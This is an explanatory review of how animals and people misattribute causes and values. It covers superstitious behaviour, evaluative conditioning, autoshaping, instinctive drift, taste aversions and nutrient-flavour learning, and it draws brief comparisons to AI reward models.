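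Healthy people also use both kinds of learning. In two brain-imaging studies reported in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, participants mostly credited rewards to the choices that caused them, but also showed signs of crediting choices that were merely close in time. Activity in the outer orbitofrontal cortex reflected the causal links, while time-based learning was related to activity in circuits connecting movement areas of the cortex with the striatum, deeper in the brain.

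### When a superstitious rule pays

A rule that often mistakes coincidences for causes can still benefit an animal. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite evolutionary work by Foster and Kokko in discussing the idea that a readiness to assume causal relations may be adaptive. The basic trade-off is simple. If an act costs c, brings a benefit b when it really works, and has a probability p of working, then acting pays on average when

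p × b > c

If the act uses 1 unit of energy and success is worth 50, the act is worth doing whenever its chance of success is above 2%. An animal following this rule could be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still gain overall. Superstition should therefore be most common where acts take little energy, successes are valuable, and it is difficult to find out which acts work.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues' pigeons showed no overall tendency to credit their own pecks, which does not fit well with a general bias of this kind. However, the study was not designed to test the evolutionary idea, and evolution could favour particular acts without making animals overestimate their influence in general. Timberlake and Lucas note that wild pigeons often eat briefly in one place and then move away, still searching, which makes sense for a bird whose seeds lie in patches. When a timer delivers the food, the same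 searching brings no extra food but does the pigeon little harm.

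## Evaluative conditioning: liking acquired through pairing

Pairing can change what people like as well as what they do. A shopper who has often seen a perfume beside a famous actress may come to like the perfume more. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, a change in liking that results from pairing a neutral stimulus (the CS, here the perfume) with one that a person already likes or dislikes (the US, here the actress). The actress has no effect on how the perfume smells, so the extra liking is a mistake for a shopper who only wants a pleasant scent.

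Liking something is different from expecting what usually comes with it. The shopper can like the perfume more without expecting the actress to appear in the shop. In standard experiments, researchers therefore test the CS alone after the pairings (Walther, Weil and Langer, 2011). Other responses to a CS can change while liking stays the same. *Modulation of the N170 with Classical Conditioning* (Camfield, Mills and colleagues, 2016) reports two small experiments in which people saw neutral faces paired with unpleasant pictures or bursts of loud noise. An early brain response to the faces grew stronger, but people did not rate the faces as less pleasant.

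Evaluative conditioning also differs from mere exposure, in which people come to like a song or a picture simply because they have heard or seen it often. To separate the two, experimenters show two neutral stimuli equally often, one with pleasant things and the other with unpleasant things. If repetition adds 5 points to both ratings, while pairing adds 10 points to the first and takes 10 from the second, the ratings change by +15 and −5. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the pairing.

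### A picture-pairing experiment

In *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, Olson and Fazio (2001) describe the classic procedure, which Levey and Martin developed in 1975. Participants first rate a set of pictures. The experimenter, who claims to be studying physiological responses, then pairs pictures they found neutral with pictures they strongly liked or disliked. A neutral picture appears for one second, and three seconds later its liked or disliked partner appears for one second. The next pair follows after eight seconds. After repeated pairings, participants tend to like a neutral picture more if its partner was liked and less if its partner was disliked. Walther and colleagues cite a study in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20.

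*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010), the main synthesis of this research, found an average effect of d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation, across 214 studies (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Effects were larger when people were more aware of the pairings, when they could consciously see the unconditioned stimulus, and when researchers asked people directly how much they liked something instead of inferring it from their reactions.

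The effect is smaller when researchers use pairing to change existing attitudes and behaviour. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combined 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants and found an average of g = 0.21 (g is similar to d). The effect was larger on immediate than on delayed tests, and there were some signs of publication bias. In contrast to Hofmann and colleagues, this analysis found larger effects on indirect measures than on direct ratings.

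### Awareness of the pairings

If pairing works only when people notice it, they may be able to discount its influence. But participants who notice the pairing may also report the preference they think the study is looking for. Olson and Fazio designed the surveillance task to avoid this problem. In their first experiment, 45 female students watched 430 screens of words, images and blanks, each shown for 1.5 seconds, and pressed a key whenever a target appeared. Twenty screens showed one Pokémon character with something positive, such as puppies or the word "excellent", and another 20 showed a different character with something negative, such as a cockroach.

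The students then rated the first character an average of 0.64 points higher (about 0.31 standard deviations) on a scale from −4 to +4. When asked which items had appeared together, they were no more confident about the true pairings than about false ones. Their answers were almost unrelated to the size of their preference (r = 0.03). The preference also appeared on a reaction-time test in a second experiment with 56 women.

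Twelve laboratories have since repeated the task with 1,478 participants, using a procedure that Olson and Fazio had approved. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* under four definitions of awareness, each time excluding the participants who met that definition.

| People excluded as aware | Participants left | Effect (g) and 95% interval |
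|---|---|---|
| Those who correctly described both pairings (the original rule) | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Those who said that one character came with positive items and another with negative ones | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
| Those who said this and also identified the right characters | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

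The effect was statistically significant only under the original rule, but the four estimates did not differ significantly from one another, so the results do not show that the definition of awareness matters. Olson and Fazio saw the study as a successful replication, while some of their co-authors saw it as evidence against unaware conditioning.

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, reanalysed the data to find out why the original rule had produced a different result. Under that rule, a participant who had noticed only one of the two pairings still counted as unaware. When they separated fully aware, partly aware and fully unaware people, they found that the apparent effect in unaware participants came from the partly aware group. The awareness measures were also unreliable. People who passed the hardest test of awareness often failed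 easier ones, which should not happen if the tests differed only in strictness.

Questions asked at the end of a study also measure memory, which is not the same as awareness during the pairings. Someone who noticed a pairing and then forgot it would look unaware. Liking can also distort the answers, because someone who likes a character might guess that it appeared with pleasant things and so look aware without having noticed the pairing. This is a problem for studies that find stronger conditioning in people with better memory of the pairings, as Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek did with 1,161 participants in *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*. Experiments that use very brief images or distracting tasks to stop people from noticing the pairings avoid both problems. Kurdi and colleagues report that these experiments have largely found no effect.

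Conditioning without awareness could still exist, but it would have to be weak. Moran and colleagues calculate that even if the true effect were 0.12, a study would need 547 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Liking acquired through acts

People can also come to like things through their own actions. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,071 participants. In the basic task, participants saw a picture of appealing food and pressed the correct key, and a made-up brand name then replaced the picture. When the picture showed disgusting food, pressing a different key brought up a second brand name. Participants came to prefer the name that had followed the appealing food, with an average effect of d = 1.25. Hughes and colleagues call this operant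 evaluative conditioning because the name gained its value from a sequence of stimulus, act and outcome.

Unlike Pavlov's metronome, the brand name came after the food on each trial, so it could not have signaled that food was about to appear.

Liking also spread to stimuli that never appeared with food. On other trials, participants saw one of two Chinese symbols and pressed another key, which produced one of the same two brand names. They came to prefer the symbol that led to the "good" brand name, with an average effect of d = 0.93. That symbol and the appealing food led to the same outcome, and in many of the experiments their keys were also on the same side of the keyboard. The preference still appeared in the last experiment, which removed the link through keyboard side.

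These effects are larger than the average Hofmann and colleagues found, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Participants had to learn which key and outcome went with each picture, and error messages corrected their mistakes. The results therefore provide little evidence about learning without awareness.

### What happens when the pairings stop

An expectation weakens when the expected event fails to happen. Suppose a cue has an expected value of 1, and each presentation without the US removes a fifth of what remains. After ten such presentations, the value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Liking may not weaken this way. If the perfume is appealing because a good feeling has become attached to it, the shopper isn't expecting the actress, so her absence produces no negative prediction error and the liking could last indefinitely.

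The evidence that liking behaves this way is mixed. According to Hughes and colleagues, many studies have found little or no loss of liking after people see the CS alone, but others have found a reduction. In their synthesis, Hofmann and colleagues found that effects were smaller after extinction than before it, but still substantial.

Hughes and colleagues' own experiments add some support. In one, the brand names stopped following the food but still followed the symbols. Although 91% of participants then passed a test on the new arrangement, their preference between the brand names did not weaken. In another, participants saw each brand name and symbol alone 20 times. Their preference was 0.20 standard deviations smaller than that of a group that skipped this phase, but the difference was not significant. With only 98 participants, the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.61 to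 an increase of 0.20, so a moderate loss remains possible.

Across all the extinction tests, the average change in operant evaluative conditioning was almost zero (d = 0.02). Hughes and colleagues advise caution about this figure because they designed the procedures mainly to weaken the preference between the symbols. In one procedure, the brand names still followed the food, and the preference between the names grew stronger, as the researchers expected. Another procedure removed the brand names from the task, which reduced the preference in one experiment but not in a later, larger one. This second procedure is a poor test of extinction because people never saw the names on their own.

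Reversing the pairings worked better. When Hughes and colleagues swapped the foods, so that the formerly "good" brand name followed disgusting food, the preference in people's ratings fell by about one standard deviation, but their choices in an imagined supermarket did not change significantly. This procedure, called counterconditioning, gives people a new reason to dislike the name instead of just removing the old reason to like it.

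If liking does resist extinction, a mistaken preference could survive long after someone stops expecting anything to follow the cue, much as a reward model keeps its mistakes after training ends. But the human evidence would be stronger if more experiments measured liking and expectation in the same people over the same extinction trials. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that people may treat what they learn first as generally true and what they learn during extinction as true only in that setting. In that case, the original liking would persist because of how people interpret the experiment rather than because liking lacks an error signal.

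### Contingency and revaluation

Some researchers, including Hughes and colleagues, interpret resistance to extinction as evidence that liking depends mainly on how often two things occur together, not on contingency. Suppose a face appears ten times with a pleasant picture, then ten more times alone. The chance of a pleasant picture when the face appears falls from 1 to 0.5, but the number of pairings is still ten. A learner that counts pairings would like the face as much as before, while one that tracks contingency should like it less. *Associative learning of likes and dislikes*, a review of 25 years of research, also notes that some data suggest evaluative conditioning can occur where other Pavlovian conditioning does not.

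Extinction is an indirect test of this, however, because all the unaccompanied presentations come at the end, where people may treat them as a separate episode. A better test mixes them with the pairings, as Camfield and colleagues did in their first experiment. They showed each critical face with its picture or noise on only half of its appearances. Each of these faces was paired about 80 times, far more than the 20 or so after which the effect had levelled off elsewhere, yet liking did not change. This is hard to explain if only the number of pairings matters. But the experiment had just 24 participants and no comparison group that saw the faces paired on every appearance, so the mixed schedule may not be why liking stayed the same.

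Researchers can also change how people feel about the US after the pairings have ended, to test whether liking for the CS still depends on it. For example, people might learn to like a stranger's face because it appeared beside someone they admire, and then find out that the admired person behaved cruelly. In several experiments of this kind, called US revaluation, liking for the CS changed in the same direction as liking for the US. A scandal about the actress could therefore make the perfume less appealing, even if seeing the perfume alone had no effect.

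### Links, beliefs and misattributed feelings

According to associative accounts, pairing creates a link in memory between the CS and the US. When people think of the perfume, activation spreads along the link to the actress, or directly to the good feeling she evokes. Only a link to the actress explains revaluation, because the perfume will then evoke whatever people now feel about her. The awareness findings are hard to explain if links form automatically, since people should then acquire preferences from pairings they haven't noticed.

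Propositional accounts explain liking through beliefs about how things are related. Unlike a link, a belief such as "this character appears with pleasant things" can be true or false. These accounts predict that people must notice a relation before it affects their liking, which fits most of the evidence on awareness. They also explain revaluation, because people can combine a belief about the pairing with new information about the US. Extinction is harder for them to explain, because someone who knows that a brand name no longer follows appealing food has less reason to prefer that brand name, although the belief that it once did remains true.

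Researchers who defend unaware conditioning developed the implicit misattribution account. Jones, Fazio and Olson (2009), in *Implicit Misattribution as a Mechanism Underlying Evaluative Conditioning*, propose that people can mistake the source of a feeling. For example, puppies evoke a pleasant feeling, and the person wrongly attributes it to the Pokémon beside them. March, Olson and Fazio, in *The Implicit Misattribution Model of Evaluative Conditioning*, present this as one of several possible routes to a change in liking. The account is a direct example of faulty credit assignment, but it has less support than it once had because the results of the surveillance task are weak. It also does not readily explain why a later change in the US should affect liking for the CS once the feeling has become attached to the CS.

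More than one of these processes may change liking. De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, argues that the conditions for a change in liking depend on the process that produces it. This could explain why so many findings conflict. He recommends asking when a condition such as awareness is necessary, instead of looking for one answer that covers every experiment.

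### Sexual preferences for objects in quail and rats

Animals cannot rate how much they like something, so researchers infer their preferences from behaviour. In 2004, Köksal, Domjan and colleagues reported experiments in which male Japanese quail repeatedly encountered a terrycloth object just before they could mate with a female. Some males began to copulate with the object. When the females stopped appearing, these males kept responding to the cloth, while the other males responded less and less. Responding did not persist in this way when a light replaced the cloth or when food replaced the female.

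Pfaus and colleagues reported a related effect in rats in 2013. Male rats that wore a small jacket during their early sexual experience later copulated less readily without it, although the jacket played no role in mating. This shows that an incidental object can affect sexual behaviour, but not how long the effect would last if the object stopped accompanying sex.

The quail showed more clearly that such a preference can persist, but their own behaviour may have maintained it. If copulating with the cloth was rewarding, the birds still received some reward after the females were removed. This would resemble the feedback loop Skinner proposed for his pigeons, except that the act itself would supply the reward.

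## Pavlovian responses that override the consequences of an act

An animal's attraction to a cue can make it lose the reward that the cue signals. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, described several cases from their animal-training business. For one display, a raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It soon learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out and clutch it for several seconds before dropping it. When the trainers required two coins, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing grew worse although it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

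Pigs had a similar problem when they had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for each reward. They worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air, and making the pigs hungrier did not help. Eventually a pig might need about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and would not earn enough food in a day.

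In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide. At least 20% of them began grabbing the capsules instead, dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Accidental reward is a poor explanation for this, because dragging a capsule into the cage brought no food. The grabbing usually started only when the capsules began rolling down the slide towards the birds.

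Breland and Breland noticed that each species handled the tokens much as it handles food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects by pounding them. The Brelands called this instinctive drift and summarised it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". Their report is a set of trainers' observations without control groups, chosen from the failures among more than 6,000 animals. It shows that trained behaviour can break down this way, but not how often.

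### Pecking a light that signals food

Brown and Jenkins found a simpler version of the effect in 1968. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts that they wanted to know whether pigeons would learn to peck a key, a small disc on the wall, without the usual step-by-step training. They lit the key and then delivered grain, whether or not the bird had pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not lead to food, did not peck reliably.

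Psychologists call this procedure autoshaping, and they use the term sign-tracking for the approach to a cue that signals reward. According to *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006), autoshaping produces reliable pecking faster than rewarding only the pecks does. The pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag saw under timed feeding may have a similar origin.

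In autoshaping, grain often arrives soon after a peck, so accidental reward could explain the pecking. In 1969, Williams and Williams removed that possibility with an omission schedule, also called negative automaintenance. The key lit up, and food followed if the bird didn't peck it, but a peck turned off the light and no food came on that trial.

Most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than in ordinary autoshaping, and lost a substantial amount of food. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that only one bird collected more than 90% of the available rewards. Their computer simulations of the other birds lost almost half of the 50 rewards in each session and did not improve. Researchers have found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits.

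Williams and Williams also tested what made the key attractive. Pigeons pecked it only if food followed the light at least sometimes, so the light alone did not attract them. In another experiment, a second key lit up and went dark with the first, but pecking it had no effect. The pigeons mostly pecked this harmless key and so kept more of their food. When the experimenters swapped the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched too. Both keys lit up before the same feedings, so the preference must have come from what happened after a peck. The pigeons were therefore sensitive to the consequences of pecking, even though many could not stop.

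A third key stayed lit all the time, changing position after each trial. The pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available, but not when either of the other keys was also present. A light that comes on shortly before food signals it better than one that is always on, and the pigeons pecked the key with the better signal.

### How far the omission rule reduces pecking

Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman (1974), in *Autoshaping*, compared three rules in the same pigeons, using a different key colour for each rule. Pecking produced food with one colour and cancelled it with a second, the omission colour. The third colour never came with food. The birds generally pecked the omission colour less than the rewarded one but more than the one without food. Cancelling the food therefore reduced pecking, but the pecks that remained were not just a fading habit.

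Later results challenged even this more limited claim. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Some had completed about 15 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, others at least 168, and others had briefly earned food by pecking. In every condition, pecking fell to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute, close to the rate expected without reward. According to Lesaint and colleagues, Sanabria and colleagues also concluded that the remaining pecks did not differ significantly from those seen after extinction.

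In the 1969 experiment, a peck turned the light off at once, while in the 2006 experiment the light stayed on for a fixed period and food came only if the bird had not touched the key during that time. It is unclear whether this difference in procedure explains the different results. A fall in pecking is also hard to interpret. Pigeons might peck less because they have learned that pecking prevents food, because each cancelled feeding makes the light a poorer signal for food and so reduces its value to them, or for both reasons.

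These results narrow the original finding. A light that signals food can make pigeons peck even when pecking has never earned them anything, and in some experiments they keep pecking even though it loses them a considerable amount of food. But the omission rule does reduce pecking, sometimes almost to zero.

### How value can defeat a learned advantage

Suppose a pigeon leaves the lit key alone on the first few trials. Food follows the light, so the light gains value and the pigeon starts to approach and peck the key. The pecks cancel the food, so the light loses some of its value. The pigeon then pecks less and gets food again, but the food restores the light's value, which leads to more pecking.

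Dayan and colleagues turned this into a model with three learned quantities. The value of the light, v, is the average reward on trials when it comes on. The other two are the reward expected from withholding a peck, q(withhold), and the reward expected from pecking, q(peck). Each quantity moves towards the reward received by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, though the two expectations change only when the bird chooses the act concerned. The probability that the bird withholds a peck is

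P(withhold) = σ(μ × [(1 − ω) × (q(withhold) − q(peck)) − ω × v])

Here σ is the same function that turns a difference between reward-model scores into a probability. The number μ sets how strongly the bird favours the better-supported act. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the Pavlovian attraction counts relative to what the bird has learned about its own acts.

If a feeding is worth 1, training brings q(withhold) close to 1 and q(peck) close to 0. The value of the light, v, settles at the proportion of trials on which the bird withholds, because only those trials end in food. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the learned advantage of withholding contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the attraction of the light subtracts 0.8 × v.

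If the bird had been withholding on every trial, v would be 1, the bracket would equal −0.6, and the probability of withholding would be σ(−3), or about 0.05. If it had been pecking on every trial, v would be 0 and the probability would be σ(1), or about 0.73, so neither pattern can last. The probability of withholding equals v when both are about 0.38, where the bracket is about −0.1. The bird therefore pecks on about 62% of trials and loses the food each time, even though it has learned exactly what each act brings. With ω = 0.2, it would withhold on about 95% of trials.

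These values of μ and ω are illustrative, not measured in pigeons. The model shows that this kind of competition can produce pecking that loses the bird food, but not that it is the cause. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high because approaching signs of food has usually been useful over evolutionary time. They also suggest that experience could lower ω where approach keeps failing.

Other animals have similar trouble when they must move away from food to reach it. Dayan and colleagues cite Hershberger's experiment, in which chicks could not learn to run away from food even though this was the only way to get it. They also cite Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs separated from food by a curved fence. A dog released far from the fence ran around it and ate, but a dog released close to the fence ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it.

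The model could also help explain why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. Early in training, animals may choose by predicting what an act will lead to. With practice, they tend to act out of habit, relying on stored values without representing the outcome. Dayan and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian attraction interferes more with habits than with planning, and propose testing this by disabling the brain regions that support each. But in some of the Brelands' cases, the trainers changed the task, such as by requiring a second coin, which may have contributed to the decline.

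### Sign-trackers, goal-trackers and people

Animals also differ in how strongly such cues attract them. In autoshaping experiments, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach and handle the cue itself, while others, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will arrive. Neither behavior reduces the amount of food a rat receives in ordinary autoshaping. Lesaint and colleagues note that the two groups also differ in physiology and in experiments with drugs.

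Lesaint and colleagues built a model of these differences that combines two systems. One learns what each act leads to and uses that to plan ahead. The other stores a value for each thing in the cage, such as the key or the feeder, and makes the animal more likely to act on whichever has the highest value. The researchers hypothesise that dopamine carries the prediction error that updates these stored values, which would link sign-tracking to dopamine. However, reproducing the animals' behaviour does not test that link.

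The model may also explain why an animal might prefer the cue to the feeder. The feeder stays in view between trials, when it is empty, and the researchers assume this lowers its value. The light appears only shortly before food, so it keeps more of its value.

The simulated pigeons kept pecking when the stored values had a weight of 0.9, like most of the birds in the 1969 experiment. They soon stopped when the weight was 0.2, like the birds in the 2006 experiment. Lesaint and colleagues propose that the earlier study had mainly sign-trackers and the later one mainly goal-trackers. This is possible, but they chose the weights by hand to match the results and simulated both studies with the same task, even though the procedures differed. A better test would be to classify pigeons during ordinary autoshaping and then check whether the sign-trackers lose more food when pecking starts to cancel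 it.

People show a related bias in go/no-go tasks, in which they must learn when to act and when to hold still. Lesaint and colleagues cite work by Guitart-Masip and colleagues showing that many people find it hard to learn to withhold an action to get a reward. A Pavlovian explanation is that the prospect of reward encourages action, much as the lit key encourages pecking. This explanation predicts that the difficulty depends on whether people are trying to win something or avoid a loss. Difficulty in holding still is not enough to support it, because people might find that hard whatever was at stake.

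Punishment is harder to fit into the same scheme. Dayan and colleagues point out that signs of reward almost always evoke approach, whereas threats can evoke withdrawal, freezing or even attack. They cite a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more.

### A sound prediction and a bad response

In Dayan and colleagues' model, the pigeon's evaluation is accurate. With the numbers used above, food follows the light on 38% of trials and the light has a value of 0.38. The bird also correctly estimates what pecking and not pecking bring. The pecking that loses it food therefore comes from misdirected control. The Pavlovian system can value the same outcomes as the system that learns about acts, but it has only a few fixed responses, mainly approach and withdrawal.

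In Lesaint and colleagues' model, the problem comes partly from what the learner records. It stores a single value for the key, which cannot represent that the key is worth having lit but not worth pecking. Even so, correcting the prediction would help less than redirecting the bird's pecking to a harmless key.

The parallel with AI reward models is weak here. A reward model only outputs a score and has no built-in response to things that score highly. In RLHF, the score affects the policy through training, so if adding a numbered list lowered the score, training would tend to remove the lists. A policy may still keep habits from its earlier training, but a high score does not trigger them the way a lit key triggers pecking.

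Engineers can build this kind of response into a machine. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes "Pavlovian control", in which a system learns to predict an event and produces a fixed response whenever the prediction crosses a threshold. Such a machine could repeat the pigeon's mistake if its response prevented the event it was predicting. But the designer would have chosen the response and could replace it without retraining the predictor.

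## Taste aversions and flavour preferences: learning limited to certain cues

Animals learn about some cues more easily than others, even when the cues come before the same outcome. Rats that fall ill after drinking readily learn to avoid the taste of the drink, but not a light or noise that accompanied it. Psychologists call this selective association. The usual explanation, known as preparedness, is that animals evolved to connect some kinds of events more easily than others.

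The American psychologist John Garcia came across the effect in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that the radiation seemed to have little effect on rats except that they drank less, and only in the radiation chamber. The water bottles there were plastic, while those in the home cages were glass, so the water may have tasted slightly different. When Garcia and his colleagues added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank much less.

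### Taste, light and noise

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared taste with light and sound. Rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats ill, while others received electric shocks to the feet. After several pairings, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

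| | Aversion to the taste | Aversion to the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| After illness | Strong | Weak |
| After shock | Weak | Strong |

The crossed design rules out two simple explanations. If taste were just the more noticeable cue, shock should also have produced a stronger aversion to it. If illness were just the worse experience, it should have produced stronger aversions to both cues. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues then found the same pattern with food pellets, where shock made rats avoid a particular pellet size and illness made them avoid a particular taste.

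Domjan points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Rats that have just been ill might avoid any new taste, and rats that have just been shocked might avoid any new light or noise, without connecting the two events. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but soon fade. Shock made rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises when they were tested immediately, but not five minutes later. Lithium made rats avoid a new taste after 35 minutes, but not after six hours.

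Miller and Domjan then ran a version in which these effects could not explain the result. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by illness, shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had been ill received a shock and the rats that had been shocked became ill, so both groups had experienced illness and shock. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock or a taste that had preceded illness. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

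Another objection is that adult rats have already learned what tends to cause what. Every meal pairs a taste with later feelings in the gut, whereas lights and noises more often accompany events outside the body. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested five-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, so the researchers used a cardboard floor in place of the light and noise. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and shock did the reverse. One-day-old pups gave similar results, so the effect does not require much experience after birth.

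### Illness that comes hours after a meal

Most conditioning is much weaker when more than a few seconds separate the cue from the outcome, but taste aversions can form even when the gap is hours long. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin let rats drink saccharin and later spun them on a turntable. The rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the spinning began nine hours after they drank it.

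A rat could not single out the taste over such delays by closeness in time alone. If the blame an event received halved with every ten seconds between it and the illness, a taste from 30 minutes earlier would receive almost none. If the blame halved only every hour, the taste would keep about 71% of the full amount, but every later sight and sound would keep more, so the rat would fear almost everything it had met between the meal and the illness.

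The psychologist Sam Revusky proposed that selective association solves this problem. If rats associate illness mainly with tastes, a rat that drinks nothing else before falling ill has few other cues to link to the illness. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, accept part of this theory but note that it predicts learning over unlimited delays when no other tastes intervene. In fact, aversions weaken with longer delays even then.

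Kalat and Rozin suggested that a longer delay between drinking and poisoning weakens the aversion because the rat gradually learns that the taste is safe. They gave some rats a new drink once, 30 minutes before poisoning, and gave others the same drink twice, first four hours before poisoning and again 30 minutes before. If delay matters because the memory of the taste fades, the second drink should have refreshed the memory and produced at least as strong an aversion. The rats that drank twice learned a weaker aversion in all four experiments, one of which used shorter delays. This counts against simple fading, although the first drink may have reduced later learning by making the taste less new, without any gradual learning over the next few hours.

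### New foods and familiar foods

If a rat drinks both a new and a familiar solution before being poisoned, it learns a much stronger aversion to the new one, even if it drank the familiar one closer to the poisoning. In general, a cue that an animal has already met without consequence is harder to condition later, an effect psychologists call latent inhibition.

Kalat and Rozin found that a single earlier drink weakened the aversion. Three or seven earlier drinks had no significantly greater effect, and one drink three weeks before the poisoning worked about as well as one the day before. Rats can therefore remember a taste for weeks, so forgetting the taste is unlikely to be why they fail to learn aversions over a six-hour delay.

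American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* points out that people have often eaten new things without becoming ill and become ill without eating anything new, so blaming the new food may not be an obvious choice. One justification is that a familiar food is much less likely to be poisonous. Suppose that 5% of new foods are poisonous and that a poisonous food causes illness half the time. After four meals without illness, the chance that a food is poisonous falls from 5% to about 0.3%. On this reasoning, however, each safe meal should further protect a food from blame, which Kalat and Rozin's results do not clearly show.

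### How the brain connects a flavour with later illness

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the mouse brain links a flavour to illness that comes later. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and 30 minutes later received an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, mice for which the flavour had been new avoided it, but those that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

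Brain-wide scans of activity pointed to a network in the amygdala that responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one during drinking, illness and the later test. The researchers then recorded from individual neurons in one part of this network, the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. Almost all the neurons became less active once drinking ended, so continuous firing probably does not bridge the delay between drinking and illness.

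When the researchers stimulated CGRP neurons, which signal illness in the hindbrain, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water changed little. Lithium had the same effect, but not in mice without CGRP neurons. The flavour neurons that reactivated most strongly also showed the largest increase in response when the mice later tasted the flavour again.

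In a commentary on the study, Carter (2025) describes this reactivation as a mechanism that can explain how animals learn despite the gap between eating and illness. Zimmerman and colleagues say more cautiously that it may support learning. They did not block the reactivation while leaving the rest of the illness signal intact, so they did not show that learning requires it. They also compared only one new flavour with water, so they did not test whether the signal can pick out one of several recent flavours.

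Something must also mark the flavour neurons until the illness begins. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, increased the activity of the enzyme PKA in the central amygdala for tens of seconds. They suggest that this increase starts longer-lasting changes that make the neurons easier to reactivate, but they did not follow those changes through the delay. The CGRP neurons may also have a role beyond signalling illness. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that they are also active during eating, and that taste learning depends on this activity.

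### Learning which flavours bring nutrients

Animals also learn to prefer flavours that come with nutrients. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) explains that omnivores have a few built-in preferences, such as liking sweetness and avoiding bitterness, but must learn most of what is good to eat from its effects after they swallow it. Anthony Sclafani, a co-author of the review, studied this learning by having animals lick a flavoured drink while a tube delivered a different liquid straight to their stomachs, which separated flavour from digestion. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* calls this arrangement an electronic oesophagus.

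Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, used the method with mice. Licking one flavour delivered glucose to the stomach, and licking another delivered water. After six days, the mice's preference for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area during training, the preference barely changed (48% before and 53% after). Silencing them did not stop mice from learning to avoid a flavour followed by lithium, so learning about nutrients and poisons depends on partly different circuits.

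Nutrients in the stomach caused dopamine release in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, beginning about 48 seconds after a liquid meal reached the stomach. Grove and colleagues then stimulated the dopamine nerve endings in this area 20 seconds after mice licked a calorie-free flavour, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. They did not work for the stimulation alone, which suggests that the signal adds value to flavours rather than to any act that precedes it.

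Other studies complicate this account. *Dietary sugars* reports that blocking dopamine D1 receptors in either the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens, another target of dopamine neurons, prevented rats from learning a glucose-based preference. But Grove and colleagues found no dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens when nutrients reached the stomach. The evidence also conflicts on what the gut detects. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* found that mice strongly preferred flavours paired with glucose over flavours paired with MDG, a similar molecule that the body cannot use for energy. This suggests that the body must use the sugar for the preference to form. But MDG activates the same gut sensor as glucose, and it also triggered dopamine release in the amygdala in Grove and colleagues' mice.

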